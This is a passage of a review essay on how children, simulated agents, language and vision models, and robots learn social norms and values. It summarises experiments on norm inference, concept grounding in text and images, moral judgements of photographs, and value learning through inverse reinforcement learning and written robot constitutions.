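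The infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character that had copied them, or welcomed one that hadn't. Köster and Hepach take this as a sign of surprise, although the infants didn't look longer at these endings. They also acknowledge that infants may have learned only that those who act alike get a friendly response. An infant could expect a character to be shunned for acting differently, much as she expects a dropped cup to fall, without thinking the character deserved it.

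By the age of three, children sometimes infer a norm without seeing any such reaction. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* that children could do this after one demonstration. A child saw someone do something new with an unfamiliar object, then protested when another person used the object differently. The first person had given no sign in words or behaviour that there was a right way to use it. An earlier experiment, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, also left out phrases such as "this is the way it goes".

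Schmidt, Butler and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". These children seem to start by assuming that what somebody does deliberately is what everyone should do, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. This assumption lets them learn quickly but is often false. A child who sees a man tap a jar before opening it may object when the next person doesn't tap it, although there is no rule about tapping jars.

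These children had also been hearing words like "should" for years, so the assumption itself might come partly from language. Schmidt et al. suggest that children under three may need more verbal instruction to infer norms, particularly for conventions.

Children don't always rely on protest even when it is available. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found that a group's actions influenced young children more than the group's reactions to those actions. A child might therefore learn to speed from a family that speeds but complains about speeding.

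### How far a rule reaches

A learner who knows that an act broke a rule still has to work out what the rule covers. Suppose a farmer scolds a boy for opening a gate and letting the hens out. The rule might forbid only opening the gate, or it might also forbid walking past when somebody else has left it open.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people can use statistics to work out which rule lies behind a set of examples. Under the size principle, the narrowest rule that fits the examples is the most likely, other things being equal, because a broader rule would probably have produced more varied examples.

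Suppose somebody opened the gate in one third of hen escapes and failed to close it in the other two thirds. If the rule covered both, the chance that three scoldings in a row would all be for opening the gate is ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 1 in 27. If the rule covered only opening the gate, all three would have to be for that. So a boy who started out thinking the two rules equally likely should, after three scoldings for opening the gate, be about 96% sure that the rule covers only opening it.

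In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues tested the idea with made-up rules. People who saw examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to people who failed to prevent it (described in the blog post *Learning social rules*, 2016).

One example was enough, which is surprising because a single scolding would make the boy only 75% sure of the narrow rule if he had started out thinking both rules equally likely. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have learned from earlier rules that most rules are about what people do, not what they allow. If the boy already thought the narrow rule nine times as likely as the broad one, one scolding would make him 96% sure of it.

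The calculation assumes that the farmer scolds people for all kinds of violation. But he may be more likely to notice someone opening a gate than someone walking past it, in which case the boy should be less confident.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) used the same principle to study whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island inhabited by creatures called Hibbles and Glerks, about a third of whom wore ribbons. In one version, 20% of the islanders were Glerks. The adults saw four Glerks wearing ribbons and each time heard, "This is against the rule."

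If ribbons were forbidden to everyone, each offender would have a one in five chance of being a Glerk, so the chance that all four were Glerks would be 1 in 625. If ribbons were forbidden only to Glerks, all four offenders would have to be Glerks. An unbiased learner should therefore be almost certain that Hibbles may wear ribbons.

| Offenders' group as a share of the islanders | Chance that the rule covers both groups, by the size principle | Adults' judgements that applied the rule to the other group |
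|---|---|---|
| 20% | Less than 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The adults' judgements shifted in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone. But no single strength of bias explains all three rows. The first row would require people to start out thinking a general rule about 240 times as likely as a narrow one, and the last row only about twice as likely. Perhaps different people start with very different assumptions.

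Group size also affected the judgments of seven- and eight-year-olds. Five- and six-year-olds mostly judged that the rule applied to everyone, even when the offenders came from the small group.

In his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), the philosopher Joshua May objects that Nichols's account relies mainly on testimony, since learners have to be told what counts as a violation. That is true of the island experiment, but parents seldom explain a rule's exact scope and often say little more than "no" or "don't", as Partington and colleagues note. The statistics would work equally well if the farmer scowled, so this kind of learning might not need language, although nobody in these experiments learned from scowls alone.

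### Artificial agents that learn norms

Researchers have built simulated agents that learn norms from other agents' behaviour, without being told what the norms are. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents can punish each other with a zapping beam, and every agent gets a record of who zapped whom and in what circumstances. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Each agent also gets a built-in reward for punishing what the group disapproves of.

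Agents begin by zapping more or less at random, but if some happen to punish one kind of behaviour slightly more often, the others learn to punish it too. In two simulated problems that required cooperation, this reduced freeloading and left the agents better off on average.

The agents didn't have to learn what counted as punishment, because the researchers specified that zapping meant disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues discuss car horns as a real example, but a horn can signal either a warning or a rebuke, and an observer of people would have to learn the difference.

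Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that can learn rules without punishments. The agents gather apples, and a newcomer assumes that the others are pursuing their own interests while following shared rules, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. When an agent acts against its own interests, the newcomer takes this as evidence of a rule.

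For example, suppose a hungry agent would pass up an apple 10% of the time if no rule protected it and 90% of the time if one did. Each apple the agent passes up then multiplies the odds that the rule exists by nine. A newcomer who at first gave the rule a 1% chance would give it about an 88% chance after seeing the agent pass up three apples.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents learned norms from far less experience than agents that learn from punishments. The norms also persisted when experienced agents "died" and newcomers replaced them.

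The method works only if the newcomer knows what the others want. If the agent disliked apples, it would pass them by with or without a rule, so the newcomer would learn nothing about the rule. The researchers also gave their agents a set of possible rules to choose from, including the idea of foreign territory. A person watching an unfamiliar society is told neither what its members want nor which rules to consider.

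### Telling morality from custom

Punishment shows that people care about a rule, but not why they care. A man who wears swimming trunks to a funeral may get angrier looks than a man who lies about why he was late.

Vinitsky and colleagues note that societies also enforce "silly rules", which do no direct good or harm. Their agents could learn such rules as easily as useful ones, because the classifier records only what the group punishes. The infants in Köster and Hepach's experiment also watched arbitrary actions. There is nothing wrong with throwing balls in the air, but the infants still seemed to expect disapproval.

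*Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* cites experiments in which three-year-olds protested both when someone harmed another person and when someone broke the rules of a simple game. The strength of a reaction doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of case either, since the four-year-olds in the chalk study thought an unfair share was about as bad as wearing pyjamas at school.

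An observer could also look at whether anybody gets hurt, a clue that works for hitting but less well for cheating or reading someone's letters. Another clue is whether people hold outsiders to the rule. Partington and colleagues cite Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), among others, for the possibility that children treat moral norms as more universal than conventional ones.

Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people also use consensus to infer whether a moral claim is true for everyone. May compares this with learning about the seasons. A child in Australia may think July is a winter month everywhere until she sees films in which people call it summer. Similarly, she might decide that a rule against marrying cousins is local after learning that other societies allow it.

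But consensus is at best indirect evidence of what people ought to do. Every society might share a cruel practice, and people disagree about many questions that they all consider moral.

Children enforce only some of the rules that a group proposes. In *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms*, puppets suggested either sharing half of one's stickers or sharing none. Older preschoolers protested when someone broke the generous rule but not when someone broke the selfish one. They seem to have judged the rules by a standard they already had. The experiment can't show whether they first learned that standard from words or from getting less when someone else divided things selfishly.

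### Whether wrongness itself can be seen

Perhaps an observer doesn't have to infer standards from people's reactions, because some wrongs are visible. Robert Audi argues for this view in *Moral Perception Defended* (2015). If you see an aid worker give the largest box of food to the smallest of several equally needy families, you may see that this is unjust without having to infer it.

Audi thinks you see injustice, which has no shape or colour, by seeing other things, such as the boxes and the families. This is roughly how you greet someone by raising your hand. A dog could watch the same scene without seeing any injustice. Seeing the injustice also involves a felt sense that the act doesn't fit the situation.

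Sceptics can reply that you see only the boxes and quickly judge the division unjust. Faraci (2015), in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, raises a different objection that applies even if Audi is right that people can perceive wrongness. Faraci imagines a man called Norm who sees his friend Vera scowl when a bus cuts them off. Norm may literally see that she is angry, but he can know this by seeing it only if he already has some grasp of the connection between scowls and anger. Likewise, someone who sees that an act is wrong must already have some grasp of the connection between such acts and wrongness.

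Norm could have learned about scowls by watching what scowling people did next. It is much less clear what someone could watch to learn that unequal boxes are unjust. Watching the other families protest would show what they think of the division, not whether they are right. Faraci argues along these lines that moral knowledge can't come from perception alone.

Audi accepts that moral perception requires some background understanding. So does *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, which argues that seeing value is more like seeing emotion than seeing colour, and that seeing value and seeing emotion both depend on education and mastery of concepts. For example, people can mistake tears of joy for tears of grief and then learn to see the face differently.

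This agreement matters more than the dispute for the question of grounding. A chess player may see checkmate at a glance, but she couldn't have done so before she learned the rules. Similarly, people may see that something is wrong by using a moral concept they already have. If so, seeing it wouldn't explain how they first got the concept. The background understanding might still come from feelings and social experience. Audi leaves open how far it depends on language.

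### What talk adds, and where it misleads

Talk can show whether somebody is following a rule or just doing what she likes. In a silent film, a guest who always picks the blue cup might be doing either. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children first chose the items they preferred, then heard someone recommend different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the recommendation as a norm than when the speaker presented it as a personal preference.

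People can also use language to give reasons for a rule. If the farmer explains that foxes will eat the hens, the boy can work out that he should close the gate whoever opened it, and that the rule is pointless if the henhouse is empty. Without the explanation, he would need many examples to learn this, including some that might never occur on that farm. People can discuss imaginary cases too, such as what the boy should do if closing the gate would trap a child outside with a bull.

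Talk has its clearest advantage over observation when nobody meets an ideal. Suppose everyone in a town believes they should give a tenth of their income to the poor, but nobody does, and nobody complains because they are all equally guilty. An observer would see no giving and no complaints from which to learn the ideal. The agents designed by Vinitsky and colleagues count every unused chance to punish someone as approval, so they would learn that the town approved of giving nothing.

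However, people can misreport what they value. The townspeople may praise generosity only because their neighbours do. A manager may say she hires purely on merit, and believe it, while always choosing people from her old school. Her hiring record is better evidence of what she values than her own account.

Talk can also pass on standards that experience later changes. Faraci discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's example of Alice, who believes that homosexuality is wrong because she has learned this from scripture. After getting to know the two men next door, she comes to believe that nothing is wrong with their relationship, although nobody has given her a new principle. May suggests that many Americans changed their minds when people they already loved came out as gay. He thinks they noticed that accepting those people was inconsistent with rejecting others, so the change involved reasoning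 as well as acquaintance.

Speaking is also something people do, so the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe applies to it too. If Ella says she believes in equal shares, she may want equal shares, or want to seem generous, or be repeating her father's words. Her statement is more convincing if she gives her brother two biscuits when nobody else is watching.

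## What models trained on text or images know about values

Children hear people talk and watch what they do at the same time, so it is hard to tell which taught them that a division was unfair. These sources are easier to separate in AI models, because developers train some models on text alone, some on images alone, and many on both. If a model trained only on text matches people's understanding of a word in some respect, text must contain enough information to learn that part of the word's meaning.

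Children may not learn the same way, since a person would need about 20,000 years to read the training text of GPT-3, an early language model. A model's failures are also harder to interpret than its successes, because a model may fail to pick up information that its data contains, just as the homesigners may have missed something that was there to see.

### What text conveys about words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. Some ratings covered general impressions, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, or by moving a particular part of the body.

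The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings resembled one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. Each model counts once per feature in this table.

| Features | Cases in which a model was not detectably less similar to people than they were to each other |
|---|---|
| General impressions | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues compared how the models and people related words, for example whether they put "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 resembled people only slightly less on the senses than on general impressions, but far less on movement. The two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

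This is fairly good news for learning values from text. People associate fairness with feelings, which were among the general impressions the models captured best, and they don't smell it or carry it out with a particular limb.

The models trained on images matched people better on visual features, touch, and how easily a word brings a picture to mind. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

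### What comes to mind for an abstract word

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models the task that Harpaintner and colleagues had given people in Ulm. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, translated into English. Another model sorted the answers into the original four categories: sensory or motor, inner states and emotions, social, and verbal associations.

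The researchers tested whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words. Suppose people list many feelings for "argument" and almost none for "theory". A model that does the same gets a high correlation for feelings, but one that lists more feelings for "theory" than for "argument" gets a low correlation, even if it lists as many feelings overall as people do. A model's score is its average correlation across the four categories.

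The researchers also had the models rate how strongly they associated each of 751 nouns with 14 things, including colour, emotion and morality.

| | Listing what comes to mind | Rating words |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement between two groups of people | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
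| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 |

Llama 3.1 70B scored best of the 21 models on the lists. Compared with people, the models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings and other inner states. They gave about the right number of sensory and social answers overall, but often for the wrong words. Larger models did no better. Qwen3 8B, one of the smaller ones, scored 0.37.

Translation could explain some of the gap, because the people saw German words and the models saw English ones. It can't explain all of it, because a second experiment used only English and had a similar result. In that experiment, the models gave five clues to help a partner guess each of 235 abstract words, and the best score was 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people.

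In these ratings, Qwen3 8B, a text model, correlated at 0.81 with people on sensory questions, while a vision-language model of the same size and family correlated at only 0.30. Text therefore seems to contain more about the senses than the older models had extracted from it. Movement was still a weakness, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was 0.12, although the test had only one question about it.

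### A missing concept or a habit of answering

The lists may be unusual because the models lack part of what people know about abstract concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that larger models and better training on text may not close this gap. Alternatively, the models may encode information about the feelings but not list them first.

The ratings support this second explanation. On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human level when they rated words and 32% when they made lists. Models also resembled people somewhat more before developers trained them to follow instructions, so this training may have changed how they answer. However, those earlier versions could do the task only when given sample answers, which may have influenced their lists.

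Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal features of two small models and found some whose activity rose and fell with people's ratings. When they amplified a feature related to inner states, the share of the model's answers related to inner states rose by 9.4 percentage points. This shows that the model could produce more of these answers, but not that it would give them for the right words.

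The results for concrete words in *The Grounding Gap* cast doubt on its claim that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts. In the experiment with clues, the best model scored 0.53 on concrete words, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. This gap is smaller than the one for abstract words but still large, and few people would conclude from it that the model doesn't know what concrete words such as "chair" mean.

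Part of the gap may also arise because two teams can sort the same answers differently, which the estimate of 0.97 doesn't allow for. Two of the researchers sorted 2,077 of the models' answers by hand and agreed on only 69%. Replacing the sorting model's labels with theirs barely changed the scores, but neither they nor the model had sorted the answers from Ulm.

Further training can greatly change a model's answers. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how they experience words through the senses and movement. This raised the match between how the model and people related English words to each other from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, so the model hadn't just memorised ratings for particular English words.

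But training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format improved the model's ratings much less. Wu and colleagues interpret the improvement as a reorganisation of what the model represents. Some of it could also come from learning to use the rating scale, which would explain why the format mattered so much.

Evidence also suggests that models can learn a lot about how concepts relate by predicting text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the text model LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects and asked it to name them. After 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers also used its internal representations to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions matched people's choices 52% of the time, compared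 with 33% for guessing. A text model should be at its greatest disadvantage with objects, so these results make it less likely that text is too poor a source for abstract concepts.

The lists probably result more from a habit of answering in a certain way than from a missing concept. They are also a poor test of whether anyone has a value concept. Someone who answers "justice" with "court", "law", "judge" and "verdict" has mentioned no feelings, but may be very good at spotting an unfair trial. Good ratings are also weak evidence, because a model can learn from text that people connect justice with morality without being able to tell which verdicts are just. Asking models to judge new cases would be a better test.

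### Adding pictures to words

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared two Llama text models with vision-language models built on top of them. All four answered the same written questions without pictures, so any benefit had to come from what the vision models had learned earlier. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% correctly, compared with 68.0% for its text counterpart. The larger vision model answered 85.5% correctly, compared with 78.8% for its counterpart.

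The vision models' advantage was largest for questions with the most concrete words, as one would expect if models learn what things are like from pictures. It was smaller for abstract questions but didn't disappear. However, the vision models also had extra components and further training on both text and images, so some of their general advantage may not come from the images.

Pictures also affected how the models represented abstract words. Roy and colleagues measured how closely words of similar concreteness clustered inside each model. They report that vision tightened the clusters most for the most concrete words, but in their figures the change is slightly larger for the most abstract ones. In the smaller pair of models, the average distance between words fell from 0.87 to 0.75 for the most abstract group and from 0.76 to 0.66 for the most concrete. It isn't clear that tighter clusters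 help a model understand either kind of word.

Bylinina (2026) isolated the effect of pictures more carefully in *Augustinian BabyLM*. A language model normally starts with random numbers for each word, and training improves them. Bylinina instead gave some words starting numbers calculated from pictures of the things they label, then trained the model on about ten million words of ordinary text. This resembles showing children a banana and saying "banana" before they have heard any sentences about bananas. The programs that processed the pictures were trained without text, although people had labelled the pictures used for each word.

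The visual head start improved the models' knowledge of objects. In one test, models had to rate "A cucumber is green" as more likely than "A dune is green". Those with the head start scored 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points higher across three repetitions. In a broader set of tests, they improved on questions about number and quantity, but not on social questions.

Some abstract and grammatical words also got starting numbers derived from images, presumably because they appeared in the labels. Models with these starting numbers became better at predicting such words in new text, but Bylinina's tests did not show what the models had learned about the words' meanings. There is some sign that pictures helped models with abstract words, though nobody has yet identified how, and no sign that they did harm. But the more abstract a word was, the less likely it was to label anything in a picture.

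### Fire for anger

Pictures can represent abstract ideas through stand-ins, such as a flame beside a scowling face for "angry". Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, examined whether vision models use such stand-ins to recognise abstract concepts. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words. Their main model was a version of CLIP, which is trained to give each image a numerical representation similar to its caption's. The model picked the right word for 74% of the icons in the main tests.

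The researchers built a simplified copy of parts of the model, in which they could inspect individual features. They traced the model's answer back to the features that had contributed most to it, and labelled each feature by what the icons that activated it tended to contain. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early stages, and objects such as faces and flames became more important later.

Ding and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by adding random noise to them. When they added fairly strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced contribution, the probability that the model gave to the right word fell to about a seventh of its original value. Adding the same noise to an equal number of other features had almost no effect.

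This is strong evidence that the model relied on the features the researchers had traced, but weaker evidence that it needed the feature for fire, because the noise also disturbed features for colours and shapes. A better test would disturb only the feature for fire and measure whether performance on "angry" fell more than performance on other words.

People also checked 300 of the links between features and abstract words. Among the links on which a majority agreed, 46% were stand-ins of the expected kind, and 75% had some specific connection to the word, compared with 23% of deliberately mismatched pairs. The model's stand-ins were almost unrelated to the things that captions mention most often alongside the abstract word (an average correlation of about 0.07). But the model had still learned from captions what "angry" refers to.

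"Truth" was not among the 1,355 words. The researchers needed concepts with standard visual stand-ins, so they used existing ratings to choose abstract words that were still easy to picture. "Chemistry" qualified because icons can show test tubes, but "truth" was too hard to picture. Their results therefore can't show how a vision model would handle truth. But the omission is consistent with Utsumi's finding that "truth" gained nothing from borrowed photographs, and it suggests that honesty may be hard to learn from still pictures.

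Even when a value has a standard picture, a model can know the picture without having the concept. It could learn that a pair of scales means "justice" and then label a rigged trial "justice" because there are scales on the courtroom wall.

Ding and colleagues give a made-up example of this kind of mistake. A vision-language model has to choose the best deal from three sizes of a product. It works out the price per gram and correctly chooses the largest. When the medium size carries a false "BEST PRICE" badge, the model relies on the badge instead of the calculation and chooses that size, although the prices haven't changed.

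### Moral judgments of photographs

Other researchers have tested whether models can predict people's moral judgments of photographs. Many of the pictures come from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) describe in *MoralCLIP* as 2,941 images with 820,525 ratings from 2,716 people. The ratings cover five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. According to *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), 962 of the images are morally negative and 712 are positive. Their subjects include harm, inequality and exploitation, and some show symbols instead of actions.

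A model can recognise immoral acts in pictures by using what it has learned from language. In an early example, *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022) trained a program to recognise immoral acts from written descriptions, then used CLIP to apply it to images. This works because CLIP represents a picture of a robbery much like a sentence about a robbery. The program could therefore classify the picture as immoral without having learned from any picture that robbery is wrong.

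CLIP is a poor test of what vision alone can teach because it was trained on images paired with text. If it recognizes a wrong in a photograph, the wrong may be visible in the image, or CLIP may only have learned that people condemn such things when they write about them.

Pictures seem to add moral information that text leaves out. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, found that models using text alone couldn't capture the finer differences in people's moral judgments of images, and that models combining text with vision did better. That makes sense, because a description such as "a boy holding a puppy" fits both a boy cuddling it and one squeezing it too hard. But the gain from adding pictures doesn't show that pictures would be enough without the text.

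Condez and colleagues tried to teach a version of CLIP about morality directly. They trained it to represent an image and a caption as similar if people would give them similar moral labels, even if they were about different things. The target was:

*moral similarity = 2 × (labels in common ÷ all labels that either one has) − 1*

For example, a picture of someone feeding a stray dog and a caption about helping an old man might both have only the label "care", so their moral similarity would be 1. If the caption also had the label "fairness", they would share one of two labels, and their similarity would be 0. If they shared no labels, it would be −1.

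The researchers also trained CLIP on the same images and captions without the moral labels. They conclude that the labels improved the model's ability to recognise moral content, so training on morally charged pictures with ordinary captions was less effective than also including people's judgments of them. However, only 2,401 of the 15,000 training images came from the human-rated database. The researchers labelled the rest using another program trained on that database, so most of the labels were predictions of how people would judge the images.

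If harm is easier to see than unfairness, models should recognise it more easily in images. *Tales of Morality* (2025) compared stories that people and language models wrote about images that had moral ratings. People's stories drew on the five areas of morality in a balanced way, while the models' stories concentrated on care. The imbalance remained when the researchers steered the models towards particular moral themes.

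This fits the idea that a photograph shows suffering more clearly than unfairness. But developers train many models to be kind and supportive, which could make them write about care whatever the picture shows. People wrote about fairness from the same images, perhaps because they invented background that the images left out, such as who had done the work.

A collection called Moralise could help separate these explanations. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) describes it as 2,566 pairs of images and texts, each labelled by whether the wrong is mainly in the image or in the text. Researchers could use these labels to compare models on visible harm and visible unfairness, leaving out cases in which the text reveals what happened.

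Models also predict some feelings better than others. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 vision-language models predict people's feelings about images. The models' ratings generally correlated with people's at above 0.75, but the models were worst at identifying images that provoke anger or surprise. Anger, the feeling most relevant to lies and unfair divisions, may be hard to predict because it often depends on who caused the situation and why, which a single image may not show.

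### Models that have seen only images

Finding out what vision can teach without language requires models that learned from images with no captions or labels. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) included such models among 180 vision systems and tested whether a system's internal representation of an image could predict how pleasant, exciting or beautiful people found it. For each image, the researchers fitted a simple formula to people's ratings of all the other images, then used it to predict the rating for that one.

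The researchers first tested 72 models trained to recognise objects. On 900 images, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.69 for excitement, 0.66 for pleasantness and 0.75 for beauty. These models had learned from images labelled with categories such as animal names, so language had played a small part in their training. But models trained without labels predicted people's feelings just as well. Untrained models did much worse, so the information came from training on images and not just from the models' design.

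This suggests that images contain much of the information needed to predict how people will feel about them. That matters for Prinz's view that people recognise wrongness through emotion, because a system with no feelings could still learn which sights tend to cause them. But Conwell and colleagues studied feelings, not moral judgments, and a picture of rotting food may be as unpleasant as a picture of a beating even though only the beating is wrong.

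Ding and colleagues also repeated their study of icons with DINOv2, which was trained only on images. DINOv2 has no representation of the word "angry", so one of their methods was to average its representations of icons that people had labelled "angry". The model showed a similar progression from colours and shapes towards objects, and it relied much less than CLIP on writing in the icons. But people had drawn the icons to convey abstract ideas and sorted them by word, so the result doesn't show that the model would have grouped the angry icons together without that help.

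A more direct test would apply the method of Conwell and colleagues to the Socio-Moral Image Database. If models trained only on images could predict people's ratings for care but not for fairness, this would support the idea that harm is easier to see than unfairness. Even if they could predict both, the images would have supplied only the visible signs of unfairness, because the formula would have been fitted to people's judgments of which pictures are unfair.

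## Value learning in robots and multimodal agents

A robot has to decide what to do as well as recognise which scenes people would call unfair. Developers can try to give it values by having it learn from people's behaviour, giving it written rules, or training it on pictures and words together. Each approach needs different data, and gaps in that data lead to different mistakes.

### What a value means and how much it matters

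Two drivers can agree about which route wastes more fuel and still choose differently, because one of them cares more about getting home early. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns what each value means separately from how much weight a particular person gives it. The program infers the meaning from people's comparisons and the weight from that person's behaviour.

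The paper's example is a driver choosing between a short route through a city centre and a slightly slower motorway. Each route has an efficiency score, which reflects time, and a sustainability score, which reflects fuel. Scores closer to zero are better because they mean less time or fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
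| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, but she takes the motorway because it saves enough fuel to make up for the extra time.

An observer doesn't know any of these numbers at the start. The method finds them in three steps:

1. Somebody lists the values that matter in the situation.
2. People compare pairs of routes on one value at a time, and a neural network learns scores that reproduce their comparisons.
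3. The program uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain which routes a driver takes.

Each comparison in the second step is a number between 0 and 1:

*y = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)*

Here *a* and *b* are the two routes' scores on the value being compared, and 0.5 means a tie. Compared with the motorway, the city route gets 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. People don't have to be this precise, because they can rate each route on a simple scale and the program converts the ratings.

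One trip reveals little about a driver's weights, but other trips narrow the range of possible values. For example, the motorway is 0.8 better on sustainability and 0.3 worse on efficiency, so a driver who takes it must give efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability.

People fix the meaning of each value in advance, so the program can't account for every act by adding a new want. This removes part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But the people making the comparisons must already have the value concepts. They could press a green button instead of one marked "sustainability", so that the program needs no words, but their judgements would still reflect whatever they had learned from language.

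Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested this version of the method only in simulations, using comparisons they calculated rather than collected from people. In one simulation, firefighters balanced good professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and the program recovered the weight they gave each value almost exactly.

The program did less well on a map of Shanghai's roads. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, which the program estimated as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences between routes. Roads that save time on this map also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants only to save time chooses much the same routes as one who also wants to save fuel. The error in the weights would matter if the city opened a faster road that used more fuel.

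The method would be harder to apply to the values in earlier sections. It assumes that everyone in a group means roughly the same thing by a value, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that "fairness" can mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of work. It also adds the values up, so enough of one can make up for a lack of another. That makes sense for time and fuel, but few people think a surgeon may ignore a patient's refusal if the operation is efficient enough.

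The network is also limited to the information it receives, which for the roads was fuel, comfort and time. To learn honesty, it would need information about what speakers believe, which a list of their movements does not contain.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Players had 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as they could. In the first round, each participant's onions were near the stove, and their computer-controlled partner's were much further away. The partner signalled for help, and participants could pass it an onion, but this left less time for their own cooking.

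Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports an effect size of 0.40 for this difference. It also reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, so individuals differed far more than the two groups did.

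Recent experience also affected sharing. In the second round, participants had the distant onions, and some got help from their partner. Those who got help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others barely changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was reliable only in the first round. An agent that learned from a few minutes of play might therefore mistake the effect of one generous partner for a lasting value.

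The researchers trained one agent on each group's behaviour. The agent trained on Latino participants learned a higher reward for the other chef having an onion, and it also valued sharing more in six new kitchen layouts. In a different task, where agents could keep their money or give some to a poorer agent, the one trained on Latino participants also gave more.

In the money task, the researchers did much of the work of extending the value to a new situation, because they decided by hand that "other agent has onion" should become "other agent has the resource". They also haven't tested whether Latino and White people differ in the money task.

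It's also unclear whether the agents learned to care about their partner's success or only to value an onion in the partner's hands. Breaking the partner's stove would test this, because an agent that cared about the partner's success would stop handing over onions the partner couldn't cook.

### Written rules for robots

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws that require them to protect humans, follow orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. When roboticists were asked in 2009 about building these laws into robots, they replied that nobody could program a rule written in English. Robots controlled by vision-language models can now receive such rules in their instructions.

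*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents a way to write these rules automatically. The method starts with an ordinary picture from a robot's camera or a camera worn on a person's head. A model suggests a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes instructions that would be good or bad to follow in that scene, along with rules against the bad ones. The researchers combine many such rules into a "constitution".

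Before acting, the robot's model checks an instruction against the constitution and the picture. In one example, the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove on. The model refused, cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

The researchers also had models look for situations in which the rules led to a wrong answer, then amend the rules. This raised one constitution's agreement with people's judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than both the rules people had written and the model with no constitution.

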